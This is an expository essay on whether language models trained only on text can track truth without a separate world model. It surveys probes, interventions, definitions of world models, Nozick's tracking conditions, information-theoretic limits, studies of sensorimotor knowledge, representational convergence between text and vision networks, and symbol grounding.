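# Can language models track truth without a separate world model? What text encodes and how it could be tested

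## The question, the two positions and the terms they use

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Much of their output is true, on subjects from geography to the plots of novels, even though this training only compares predicted words with the words in the text and never compares a statement with the thing it describes. AI researchers, cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about how such training leads to true statements. The answer matters in practice because it bears on whether more and better text will make these systems reliable or whether they need another kind of component.

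Suppose someone asks a network trained only on text whether Rome or New York lies farther north, and the network answers Rome. This is correct by about one degree of latitude, which surprises people because New York has much colder winters. The network may hold something like a map and compare the two cities' positions on it. Or it may hold only relations among words, such as which words appear near "Rome" and "New York" and how words of those kinds tend to combine with "north". It could also be repeating a sentence from its training text, since the comparison is popular trivia. The answer alone does not show which of these explanations is right.

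According to the *language-sufficiency position*, the relations among words already model the world, so modelling language well is enough to track truth. According to the *world-model position*, tracking truth reliably requires an internal model of things, distinct from the associations among words. Researchers in natural language processing split almost 50-50 on a similar question in a 2022 survey, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The survey asked whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

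### Prediction, probes and interventions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "To be or not to", after which "be" should get the highest probability. Training on up to trillions of words adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the token that actually came next more probable. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Chatbots go through further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers.

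Saying that such a network "only predicts tokens" commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to treat the training goal as a full account of what the trained network computes. Training a network to predict tokens may or may not lead it to form a world model, and we can't tell which from the goal alone.

The simplest way to get structure out of text is to count. *Co-occurrence statistics* record how often words appear near one another, and a *static embedding* compresses them into one fixed list of numbers per word. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, gives each of 400,000 words a list of 300 numbers, computed from 6 billion tokens of text. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists, and some relations between words can be expressed as arithmetic. For example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman"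 gives a result close to the list for "queen". The obvious weakness is that a word's list doesn't change with context. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models* that "sharp" has the same list in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

A language model also begins with a fixed list of numbers for each token, but every layer of the network then revises that list based on the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers at "it" can come to reflect that "it" stands for the class. The numbers inside the network while it processes a particular text are called its *activations*.

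Researchers read activations with a *probe*, a simple model that they train to predict a property from them. To find out whether activations encode grammatical number, they collect sentences with singular and plural subjects, train a probe to tell the two apart, and test it on sentences it was not trained on. For the cities, the property would be latitude. The probe's simplicity matters because, as Jacob Andreas (2024) explains in *Language Models as World Models*, a powerful probe might work out the answer by itself. Its success would then be evidence about the probe rather than about the activations.

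A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see whether the output changes as it should if the activations encode that information. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased a network's information about grammatical number and found that it got worse at matching verbs to subjects. A neater example is a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Radford's group trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value followed the reviewer's mood. The network wrote positive text when they fixed that neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it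 at zero.

### Three things called a world model

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the term "world model" to that suggestion and finds no agreement on what such a model must contain or how to detect one. Three uses of the term need separate names.

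A system has a world model in the *minimal sense* if it has an internal state whose structure mirrors things and their relations, and its success depends on that state. For the cities, a network would qualify if its activations for place names fell roughly in order of latitude and its answers about north and south relied on that order. Millière and Buckner adopt a definition of this kind. It is fairly easy to meet, so a patchy map of Europe would qualify, as would the encoding of a game board inside Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves.

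The *strong sense* adds two requirements. First, the model must be globally consistent. If it places Rome north of Naples and Naples north of New York, it must also place Rome north of New York, however the question is phrased. Second, the system must be able to use the model to simulate what would happen under different conditions, such as how noon shadows in Rome would change if the Earth's axis tilted ten degrees more. Mitchell has this sense in mind when describing human world models as compressed, simulatable models that capture causes.

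A *built-in world model* is a separate component that designers add to predict states of the world. Because the designers decide where it goes, nobody has to search the network for it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes this approach from "implicit" world modelling, which arises from next-token prediction.

Andreas proposes a spectrum of world models rather than a definition, and illustrates it with the solar system. A map shows how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, but not where either will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can show where they will be, but not what would happen if Mars and Jupiter changed places, because its gears are built for today's orbits. That requires a full physical simulation, which is harder to run and much harder to set up. Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere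 between maps and orreries, and higher on the scale when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Mitchell uses the same scale and reaches a compatible conclusion, that models get maps from word statistics and have something like an orrery when they follow who does what in a story, but that there is little evidence they contain causal simulators.

Much of the public disagreement comes from people using "world model" in different senses. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to read the coordinates of places from activations, and they regard a model of space and time as a necessary ingredient of a larger world model. Their claim concerns the minimal sense of the term, or part of it. Someone who replies that language models cannot simulate physics is using a different sense, and they may both be right. A definition can also settle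 the question before any experiment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to handle data from every perceptual modality, which excludes a text-only network whatever its activations contain. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by contrast, describes a "language world model" that generates text predicting what a search engine or a computer terminal will return after an action. It is trained specifically as a world model and works entirely in language, which is hard to reconcile with treating language and world models as rivals.

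Defining the terms does not settle the disagreement. In the abstract of a later talk, *Language Models as World Models?*, Andreas (2025) calls some of the questions terminological and the most important ones empirical. In the case of Rome, the empirical question is whether anything in the network represents Rome's position.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Philosophers who study representation largely agree on two conditions for an internal state to represent something, and Millière and Buckner apply these conditions to language models. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. Researchers test the first condition with probes and the second with interventions.

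Li and colleagues write both conditions as equations. Let W be the world, X the text, and α the process by which things in the world lead people to write that text. Split the network into an earlier part f₁, which turns text into activations Z, and a later part f₂, which turns activations into output. The activations contain a world model M if some simple function g, usually a linear one, reads M off them correctly:

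g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for states w of the world.

Here φ₁ is a simple description of the world, such as "the latitude of this city". The model is also causal if

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)) for activations z,

where h picks out one aspect of the output, say which city the answer names, and φ₂ predicts that aspect from M alone. Someone who moves Rome south in M should then see the answer flip to New York. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, which leaves room for a mixture of world model and rules of thumb.

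The definition needs the word "simple" because a complicated enough g could extract almost anything. Correct predictions alone don't show that a system satisfies the equations. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no point in crediting it with a model of the game.

Their further condition is that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input X. Text often fails this condition, because its co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography and of many social facts. A probe that finds latitude in the activations may therefore have found something already present in the text. This supports the language-sufficiency position, since the text would already contain the model, but a defender of the world-model position would still need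 evidence of what the network adds.

A state can carry information and be used without being a representation, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies trigger a state in a frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state means whatever triggers it, it means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. The usual remedy is to ask what evolution or training selected the state to do. This standard makes error testable. Suppose the network is asked whether Rome or New York is farther north and answers "New York". If the probe reads too low a latitude for Rome, and raising it corrects the answer, the network misrepresented where Rome is. If the probe reads the right latitude, the error has another source. Andreas reports mismatches of this second kind on some fact-checking questions, where the probe was confidently right while the model's answer was confidently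 wrong.

### Tracking the truth

An answer can also be true by luck. Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge gives a precise way to exclude that. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), abridged from the 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick considers a person S who truly believes some statement p, and adds two conditions:

- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- If p were true, S would believe that p.

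When both conditionals hold, the belief *tracks the truth*. The conditionals concern situations close to the actual one, so a belief can track the truth even if it would not do so in every far-fetched scenario a sceptic can devise.

Nozick justifies the condition about truth, which may seem redundant when p is true and S believes it, with the example of a person floating in a tank. Operators stimulate the person's brain to produce the belief "I am floating in a tank". The condition about falsehood holds, because the person would not have this belief outside the tank. But the condition about truth fails, because the operators could just as easily have produced the opposite belief while the person was in the tank.

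Another of Nozick's cases, borrowed from Gilbert Harman, fits a learner that has only text. Someone kills a country's dictator. The newspapers report it in their first edition, and later all the media falsely deny it. One reader misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick argues that this reader does not know that the dictator was killed, because the denials would have changed the reader's mind, as they did everyone else's. A network trained only on the first edition is in the same position.

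It is disputed whether language models have beliefs, so to apply the conditions to them, one has to replace "believes p" with "outputs p when asked". The model's outputs are then linked to the facts through text, and a later tracking theory suggests how. According to *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, a true belief is knowledge if it rests on reasons that would not have obtained had the belief been false. For a language model, the training text takes the place of those reasons.

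*Truth-tracking through training* means that the model's output would have been different if the world, and therefore its training text, had been different. Rome, for example, is farther north than New York. If the Romans had built their city 200 kilometres farther south, atlases would print another latitude, and a network trained on those atlases should answer "New York" when asked which city is farther north. A network can answer correctly without tracking the truth. If it relied on the crude rule that European cities lie north of American ones, it would correctly answer "Rome" today, but it would still answer "Rome" if the city had been built at the more southern site.

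*Truth-tracking in context* means that the output changes correctly when the situation described in the prompt changes. Suppose a prompt says that, in an invented country, Bem lies a day's walk north of Coss and Arl a day's walk north of Bem. If asked whether Arl is north of Coss, the model should say yes. If the prompt instead puts Arl three days' walk south of Bem, the model should say no. Because the country is invented, facts about real places don't help. Andreas gives an example of failure from the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, which uses a short story originally from Eugene Charniak's PhD thesis. In the story, Penny advises against buying Jack a top because he already has one. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 continued the story with "He will get a top." Later models get this example right.

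The two kinds of tracking require different things inside the network. The training case compares two networks with different weights, each trained on text from its own world. A table of answers recompiled from each world's atlases would pass, though it would contain nothing like a map beyond its entries. In the context case, the weights stay the same and only the activations vary. People can write far more stories than any table can hold, so if an internal model of things is needed anywhere, it is probably needed here.

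A system can track truth in either sense without being able to justify its answer. Epistemologists call such a view externalist because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the link between belief and truth need not be available to the believer. This makes tracking a fair test for both positions, because it doesn't assume that the system has or lacks a separate world model.

### The positions at their strongest

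The best case for language-sufficiency starts from the fact that writers live in the world, so what they write varies with it. For example, neighbouring places share weather, institutions and languages, so their names appear among similar words. Barenholtz shows that static embeddings, which do not process context, support much of the decoding that others had taken as evidence of internal maps. Language models learn richer word relations from far more text. If simple co-occurrence counts support much of the decoding, these richer relations may support the rest, making a separate world model unnecessary. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models, only that successful probes do not show that they have them.

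In an essay for a general audience, *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), Barenholtz goes further and describes embeddings as "pure relations" with no meaning stored inside, from which a model can still learn to talk. This argues that text is enough for producing language. Arguing that text is enough for truth requires the further premise that relations among words mirror relations among things, and the essay's title suggests that they don't. The position's best-known supporter accepts only half of it.

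Supporters of the world-model position worry that a system can get answers right by using shortcuts. Mitchell describes a network trained to spot malignant skin lesions in photographs, which had learned that images with a ruler in them were more often malignant. It did well on pictures like those in its training set but had learned nothing about lesions. Associations among words may be similar shortcuts that work on familiar questions and fail on new ones. To be reliably right on new questions, supporters argue, a system needs something that behaves like the thing it is asked about. The programmer Yossi Kreinin writes in *LLMs aren't world models* (2025) that without some sort of world model there can be no notions of knowledge, truth and falsehood. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone will never approximate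 human intelligence, and LeCun proposes building in a world model. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, an essay in The Gradient, adds that some physical problems cannot be fully captured in symbols.

Kreinin's essay also shows the risk of arguing from current failures. Kreinin predicts that language models will never handle large code bases on their own, because that would require a model of the program. Coding agents have since proved the prediction wrong. This could mean that the task didn't require a model of the program, or that it did and the networks acquired one.

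That last option leads to a third view, that the contrast is a mistake because a good enough model of language would contain a world model. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". The same month, in remarks that Miessler (2026) transcribes in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". Andreas explains how this could work. The world passes through a series of states, and a writer describes some of them. Predicting the next sentence means inferring which states fit the story so far, working out what could follow and putting that into words. Andreas suggests that this may be the only way to generate text really reliably. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, reaches a similar view by defining language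 models as a degenerate special case of world models.

The third view depends on what "good enough" means. A perfect predictor of text might well need to know where the chess pieces stand, but engineers train finite networks, and training favours whatever lowers the error most easily. Kreinin thinks that knowing the position of the pieces would help very marginally, if at all, in predicting the moves and commentary in chess games. If that holds generally, a network can predict text very well without a world model. Sutskever's view implies that a world model improves prediction enough to be worth learning. Andreas doubts that a hard line separates a very good model of how words depend on one another from a simulator of the situation they describe.

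## The argument that language is already a model of the world

The language-sufficiency position rests on a causal chain from the world to text. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The world shapes what people perceive and do.
2. What people perceive and do shapes what they write.
3. Regularities in text therefore mirror regularities in the world.
4. A system that captures the regularities in text therefore captures those in the world as well.

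Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. A drought changes what farmers see and do, and soon afterwards what newspapers print about wheat. Step 3 is a stronger claim, because text can depend on the world without resembling it. If a farmer keeps a diary in a good cipher, every character depends on what happened on the farm, but counting which characters occur together reveals nothing about rain or wheat. The argument is therefore only as strong as people's habit, in ordinary language, of describing similar situations in similar words and mentioning together things that occur together.

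### From the company of words to a collective model

The American linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. "Oculist" and "eye doctor" fit into almost the same sentences, but many of those sentences don't work with "lawyer". In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth summed up the idea by saying that you know a word by the company it keeps. Linguists call this the *distributional hypothesis*, and every static embedding relies on it.

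*Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the hypothesis. On the weak reading, the way people use a word correlates with its meaning, whatever meaning is. On the strong reading, the pattern of use is the meaning. Neither reading mentions the world, and structuralism, the school of linguistics behind the strong reading, defines words by their relations to one another, without reference to external reality. Someone could therefore accept Harris and Firth in full and still reject step 3.

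The cognitive scientist Max Louwerse proposed an explanation for how language comes to model the world, which he called *symbol interdependency*. People understand a word partly through other words and partly through what it refers to. Because they have always used language to describe what they perceive, relations among words have come to encode relations among perceived things. In one experiment Louwerse discusses, people were faster to judge that "attic" and "basement" are related when "attic" appeared above "basement" on the screen. Psychologists had taken this as a sign that people picture a house. Louwerse found that English writers also put "attic" before "basement" more often than the reverse, so experience with word order could also explain the result. Co-occurrence statistics also encode rough geography.

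In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of why language would encode the world, which they call *collective predictive coding*. Predictive coding is the idea that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its internal model when the prediction is wrong. In the collective version, a society does this together, and language is the part of the model that its members share.

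The theory's central mechanism is a naming game. Two people perceive the same object from different angles, and one of them proposes a word for it. The other accepts the word with a probability that depends on how well it fits their own internal state, compared with the word they would have used. Neither can look into the other's head. If they repeat this over many objects, the words they settle on behave like samples from a probability distribution that takes both people's observations into account. Extended to a society, this makes each sentence m a sample from

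q(m | what everyone has perceived and done),

and a language can pool observations that no single speaker has made.

Training a language model reverses the process. People encode their internal states in text, and the network reconstructs its own state from that text. Taniguchi and colleagues call language "the sole informational bottleneck" between human minds and the network. They conclude that the network must rebuild how people's concepts relate to one another, though not the particular experiences behind them. In a related commentary, *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi (2025) extends the idea to memory and attention and describes language as an external representation that a group forms together.

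The word "must" is stronger than the argument supports. A bottleneck limits what can get through, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconstruct what lies behind it, as the enciphered diary shows. The theory also treats text as a pool of people's subjective models rather than a direct model of the world. The network's knowledge is therefore what Taniguchi and colleagues call "pseudo-objective", and it includes any errors that everyone shares. They acknowledge that the theory has limited direct evidence and does not fully cover pragmatics, which is what speakers do with words beyond their literal meaning. That gap matters because irony, tact and advertising all affect what people write.

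### When a model of a model is a model of the world

Step 4 depends on transitivity. *The case for GPT understanding language, by way of understanding the world*, an essay about an early version of ChatGPT, states that if X models Y, Y models Z, and each model is sufficiently faithful, then X is a model of Z. With a language model as X, language as Y and the world as Z, the conclusion is that the language model is a model of the world.

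The principle holds for station order on the London Underground map but fails for distance. The map shows the stations on every line in the right order, so someone who memorises it can plan a journey without ever having been to London. But its designers gave up accurate distances to make it readable, so even someone who memorises it perfectly will misjudge distances if they rely on it. Nobody could work out from the map that Covent Garden is about 260 metres from Leicester Square, or that Chesham is more than six kilometres from the next station.

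So "sufficiently faithful" has to mean faithful about particular relations. Transitivity holds only for relations that both links preserve. Writers preserve which city is the capital of which country, but they do much worse with the shapes of machine parts. One reader of the essay points out that assembly instructions for even a simple object can be incomprehensible as text but obvious as a diagram, which is why engineers make technical drawings instead of writing technical descriptions.

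Links may also be only partly faithful, and then the losses compound. Suppose what people write about animal sizes correlates at 0.7 with the real sizes, and a network's estimates correlate at 0.7 with what people write. If the relations are linear and the network has no other source, its estimates correlate with the real sizes at only 0.49.

### What no amount of training can add

Information theory turns this into an exact limit. The *mutual information* I(A;B) measures, in bits, how much learning A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Let W be the world, T the training text and M the trained model, and suppose that M depends on W only through T. The *data-processing inequality* then states that

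I(M;W) ≤ I(T;W).

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that the text and the model jointly carry about the world:

I(T,M;W) = I(T;W) + I(M;W|T) = I(M;W) + I(T;W|M).

The term I(M;W|T) is the information about the world that the model adds for someone who already has the text. It is zero because the model depends on the world only through the text. The term I(T;W|M) is the information about the world that the text adds for someone who already has the model. It cannot be negative, so I(M;W) is at most I(T;W).

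Suppose someone in ancient Rome tossed a fair coin, and nothing anyone wrote depended on how it landed. The text contains no information about the result, so a network trained on it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, however large the network is. More generally, if two possible worlds would have led people to write exactly the same text, training produces the same network in both, apart from chance variation. Training therefore cannot make the network track any fact that differs between those worlds.

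The inequality also applies to the writers. If text depends on the world only through people's minds, it can't contain more information about the world than those minds did collectively. Some text, such as the log of an automatic weather station, records the world without passing through anyone's mind. A network that also trains on photographs, or on the results of its own actions, isn't limited by the bound on text.

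The inequality does not stop a model from deriving consequences that nobody has written down. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson did this using published medical papers. Some reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, who lose circulation in their fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson found no paper that connected the two, and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A later clinical trial found that it helped some patients. The hypothesis was new, but Swanson's reasoning added no information about blood or fish oil beyond what the papers jointly implied.

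The inequality doesn't limit how many new theorems a network can prove, because a theorem is true in every possible world and so carries no information about which world is actual.

The bound also doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. If the farmer's cipher is breakable in principle, the enciphered diary contains as much information about the farm as a plain one would, even though no realistic reader could extract it. The bound describes a perfect reader, and experiments are needed to find out how close a real network comes.

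### What writers leave out

People mostly write what they expect to be news to the reader. They mention black sheep more often than white ones, partly because "black sheep" is an idiom and partly because readers already assume that sheep are white. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this *reporting bias* in 2013. In the text they counted, "murdered" was more common than "inhaled", so a system that used word frequency to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than inhaling.

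This kind of bias distorts frequencies but doesn't necessarily remove information. If writers reliably leave out the normal colour, a colour they do mention is probably not the normal one. Other sentences, such as comparisons of clouds with sheep, also provide evidence about normal colours. Networks may not use this evidence to correct the bias, however. In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that the language models of the time gave better estimates than raw counts for common but unmentioned events, but also overestimated very rare ones, sometimes making the bias in their training text worse.

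Studying people born blind is another way to find out what language can convey. Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if human understanding depends on sensory and motor experience, a network trained only on text cannot understand language the way people do. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested part of this in 2019 by asking 20 adults blind from birth, and groups of sighted adults, to sort and order animals by their appearance. The groups largely agreed on size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals by remembering descriptions, colour should have been the easiest feature for them to learn. Their errors suggested instead that they worked out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

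Kim, Bedny and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars. Talking with others had given the blind participants a working theory of colour but not all of the individual facts. This supports the language-sufficiency position, because a theory can be applied to new cases. The comparison with a language model is loose, though. Blind people touch things, move around and ask questions. A language model has no senses, but it is trained on far more text than a person encounters, including many statements that bananas are yellow.

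The most systematic comparison is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two existing collections of human ratings. In the first, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body. "Flower", for example, has separate ratings for smell and for movements of the torso. The sensory and motor comparisons used the 4,442 words that both collections share.

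Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters, but had to change "you experience" to "human beings experience" because the models kept answering that they had no body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images. For each quality, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people against how well people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of qualities on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

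| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models matched people on 6 of 14 non-sensorimotor comparisons and on none of the 22 sensory and motor ones. GPT-3.5's average ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.90, so it did not fail at the task in general. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the especially poor results on movement. People may seldom describe movements in writing, in which case better text would help, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body.

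It is less clear that images made the difference for GPT-4. Its gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on qualities closely tied to vision. How closely a quality was tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in those gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways other than images, and Gemini had images too but did not match people on any sensory or motor quality. When Xu and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, it performed about as well as GPT-4.

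A follow-up study gives some reason to doubt that the information is simply missing from text. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of a few thousand words. On separate test words, the correlation between the model's and people's judgments of which words are similar rose from 0.192 to 0.724 in English. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English correlation to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement on movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. The model probably already had some of the information it needed and learned from the ratings how to use it. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less. GPT-4o-mini was also trained on images, so the experiment can't show how much of the information came from text.

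### Whether text and images lead to the same structure

If step 3 is right, networks trained on text and networks trained on images should develop similar structures, because both learn about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes this prediction. Its name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. The paper argues that as networks grow and train on more varied data, they all converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

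They proved a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose that every event has exactly one description and exactly one image, and that no two events share either. Descriptions then occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do images. Now take a network that learns to tell things that occur together from things that don't. Its best solution is one in which the similarity of a and b equals, up to a constant, their *pointwise mutual information*,

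log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Those numbers are the same for descriptions, images and events, so all the networks arrive at the same structure. Colours behave roughly as the proof predicts. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how they occur together in text and again by how they occur together in images, and both arrangements resembled human colour perception.

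Real descriptions do not match events one-to-one. For example, no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no sentence conveys a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that convergence is limited by the mutual information between images and text.

To measure convergence in real networks, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they listed the ten other images that a vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average fraction of items that the two lists share, which would be about 0.01 by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, and they left open whether that is a lot.

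*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) soon took up that point, objecting that most of the evidence was observational and coarse-grained, and that the difficulties begin where small differences of meaning matter. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding more images and captions to choose from. With only 1,024 items, a photograph of a car and its caption may both be matched to the same other car because nothing closer is available. With millions, the vision network finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap between their matches fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between text and images stayed stable when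 the researchers compared the nearest one per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items, which shows that the two share broad categories rather than fine detail.

Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer went with greater similarity to vision networks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. With long, careful descriptions of each image, a language model's score on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with its similarity to a vision network, and still at 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.46. Skill at mathematical word problems showed no significant correlation, which would make sense if the networks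 share knowledge of visible things. Similarity scores between language and vision networks rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But this experiment again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so it does not answer the objection about fine detail.

More scale may not close the gap between vision and language networks, which Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trace to the data in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. Two photographs of city streets can look almost identical to a vision network while people describe one by its red double-decker buses and the other by its spire. The researchers also collected pictures for 15,455 analogies of the form "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text networks ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision networks less than 45%.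 The researchers prove that a simple linear translation between two networks exists only if the same analogies hold in both, so none can exist here. This is evidence against full convergence, but hardly evidence against learning about the world from text, because photographs are a poor source of facts such as which city is a country's capital.

Training methods also matter. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict an internal summary of one piece of data from another, instead of predicting words or pixels. It proves that if text and images depict the same world, and the training pairs in each link the same states of that world, the two networks learn the same structure up to a rotation. A text network of this type with 109 million parameters matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.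 Text therefore contains more of the structure it shares with images than next-token prediction readily extracts, and a language model's low match with vision models is partly due to its training.

### Two objections to text as a source

Speakers know far more than they say. A baker can feel when dough is ready, but writes only "knead until elastic". One objection to the argument is therefore that text is only a partial record of the richer models in people's heads, and a system that models text models only that record.

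Language does lose information about the world, as the ratings for movement suggest, but Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that this compression is what makes it so useful for reasoning. Half a minute of low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A description keeps the facts people care about and drops the rest, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider when working out what happens next. Rothschild supports this with the record of AI, in which only systems trained extensively on language have reasoned well across many subjects. His reply is convincing for history or law, where words carry most of the relations that matter, but it hardly addresses the baker's case. *The case for GPT understanding language, by way of understanding the world* gives a different answer, that visual input is also only an indirect trace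 of the world. Patches of colour mean nothing by themselves, but few people would doubt that a system could learn about chairs and trees by predicting enough video.

The other objection is that text mixes reports with novels and astronomy with astrology, so a network trained to imitate all of it may learn a model of what people say and no coherent model of anything else. This worry predates language models. According to Arseniev-Koehler, critics of structuralism doubted that a shared, coherent system of meanings exists, because people use the same cultural symbols in very inconsistent ways.

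But people who disagree still live in the same world and agree about most of it. An astrologer and an astronomer disagree about whether Mars affects a person's love life, yet they can look up its position in the same tables. Texts also differ in style and format according to their purpose, so a network that predicts them well has to tell a laboratory report from a horoscope. More sources also help when their errors are independent. If five witnesses are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. This calculation fails when the witnesses have copied from one another, as writers often do.

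## Whether words learned only from words can be true of anything

A sentence can be true only if its words refer to something. "Rome is farther north than New York" is true because "Rome" refers to one city, "New York" refers to another, and the first is at a higher latitude. Text contains plenty of information about both cities, but a network trained only on text has been exposed to their names and never to the cities themselves. If the names in its output refer to nothing, the output is neither true nor false, even if it looks like a true sentence.

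Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the difference with a case based on one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Some ants wander through the sand at a picnic and leave a trail that looks like the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words to someone. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it. But Luke has still said something about a particular person, the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anybody. A language model's sentences could be like Luke's message or like the ants' trail.

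### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990 about an older kind of AI program, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Suppose a learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings, and eventually back to ones already seen, never to a horse or a river. A language model computes with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but those numbers also come from text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem returns.

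*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) follows Coelho Mollo and Millière in listing five meanings of "grounding". A representation can be linked to the senses and movement, to other words, to the way speakers coordinate their usage, to a body of knowledge, or to things in the world. Cojocariu agrees with them that only the last of these, *referential grounding*, matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

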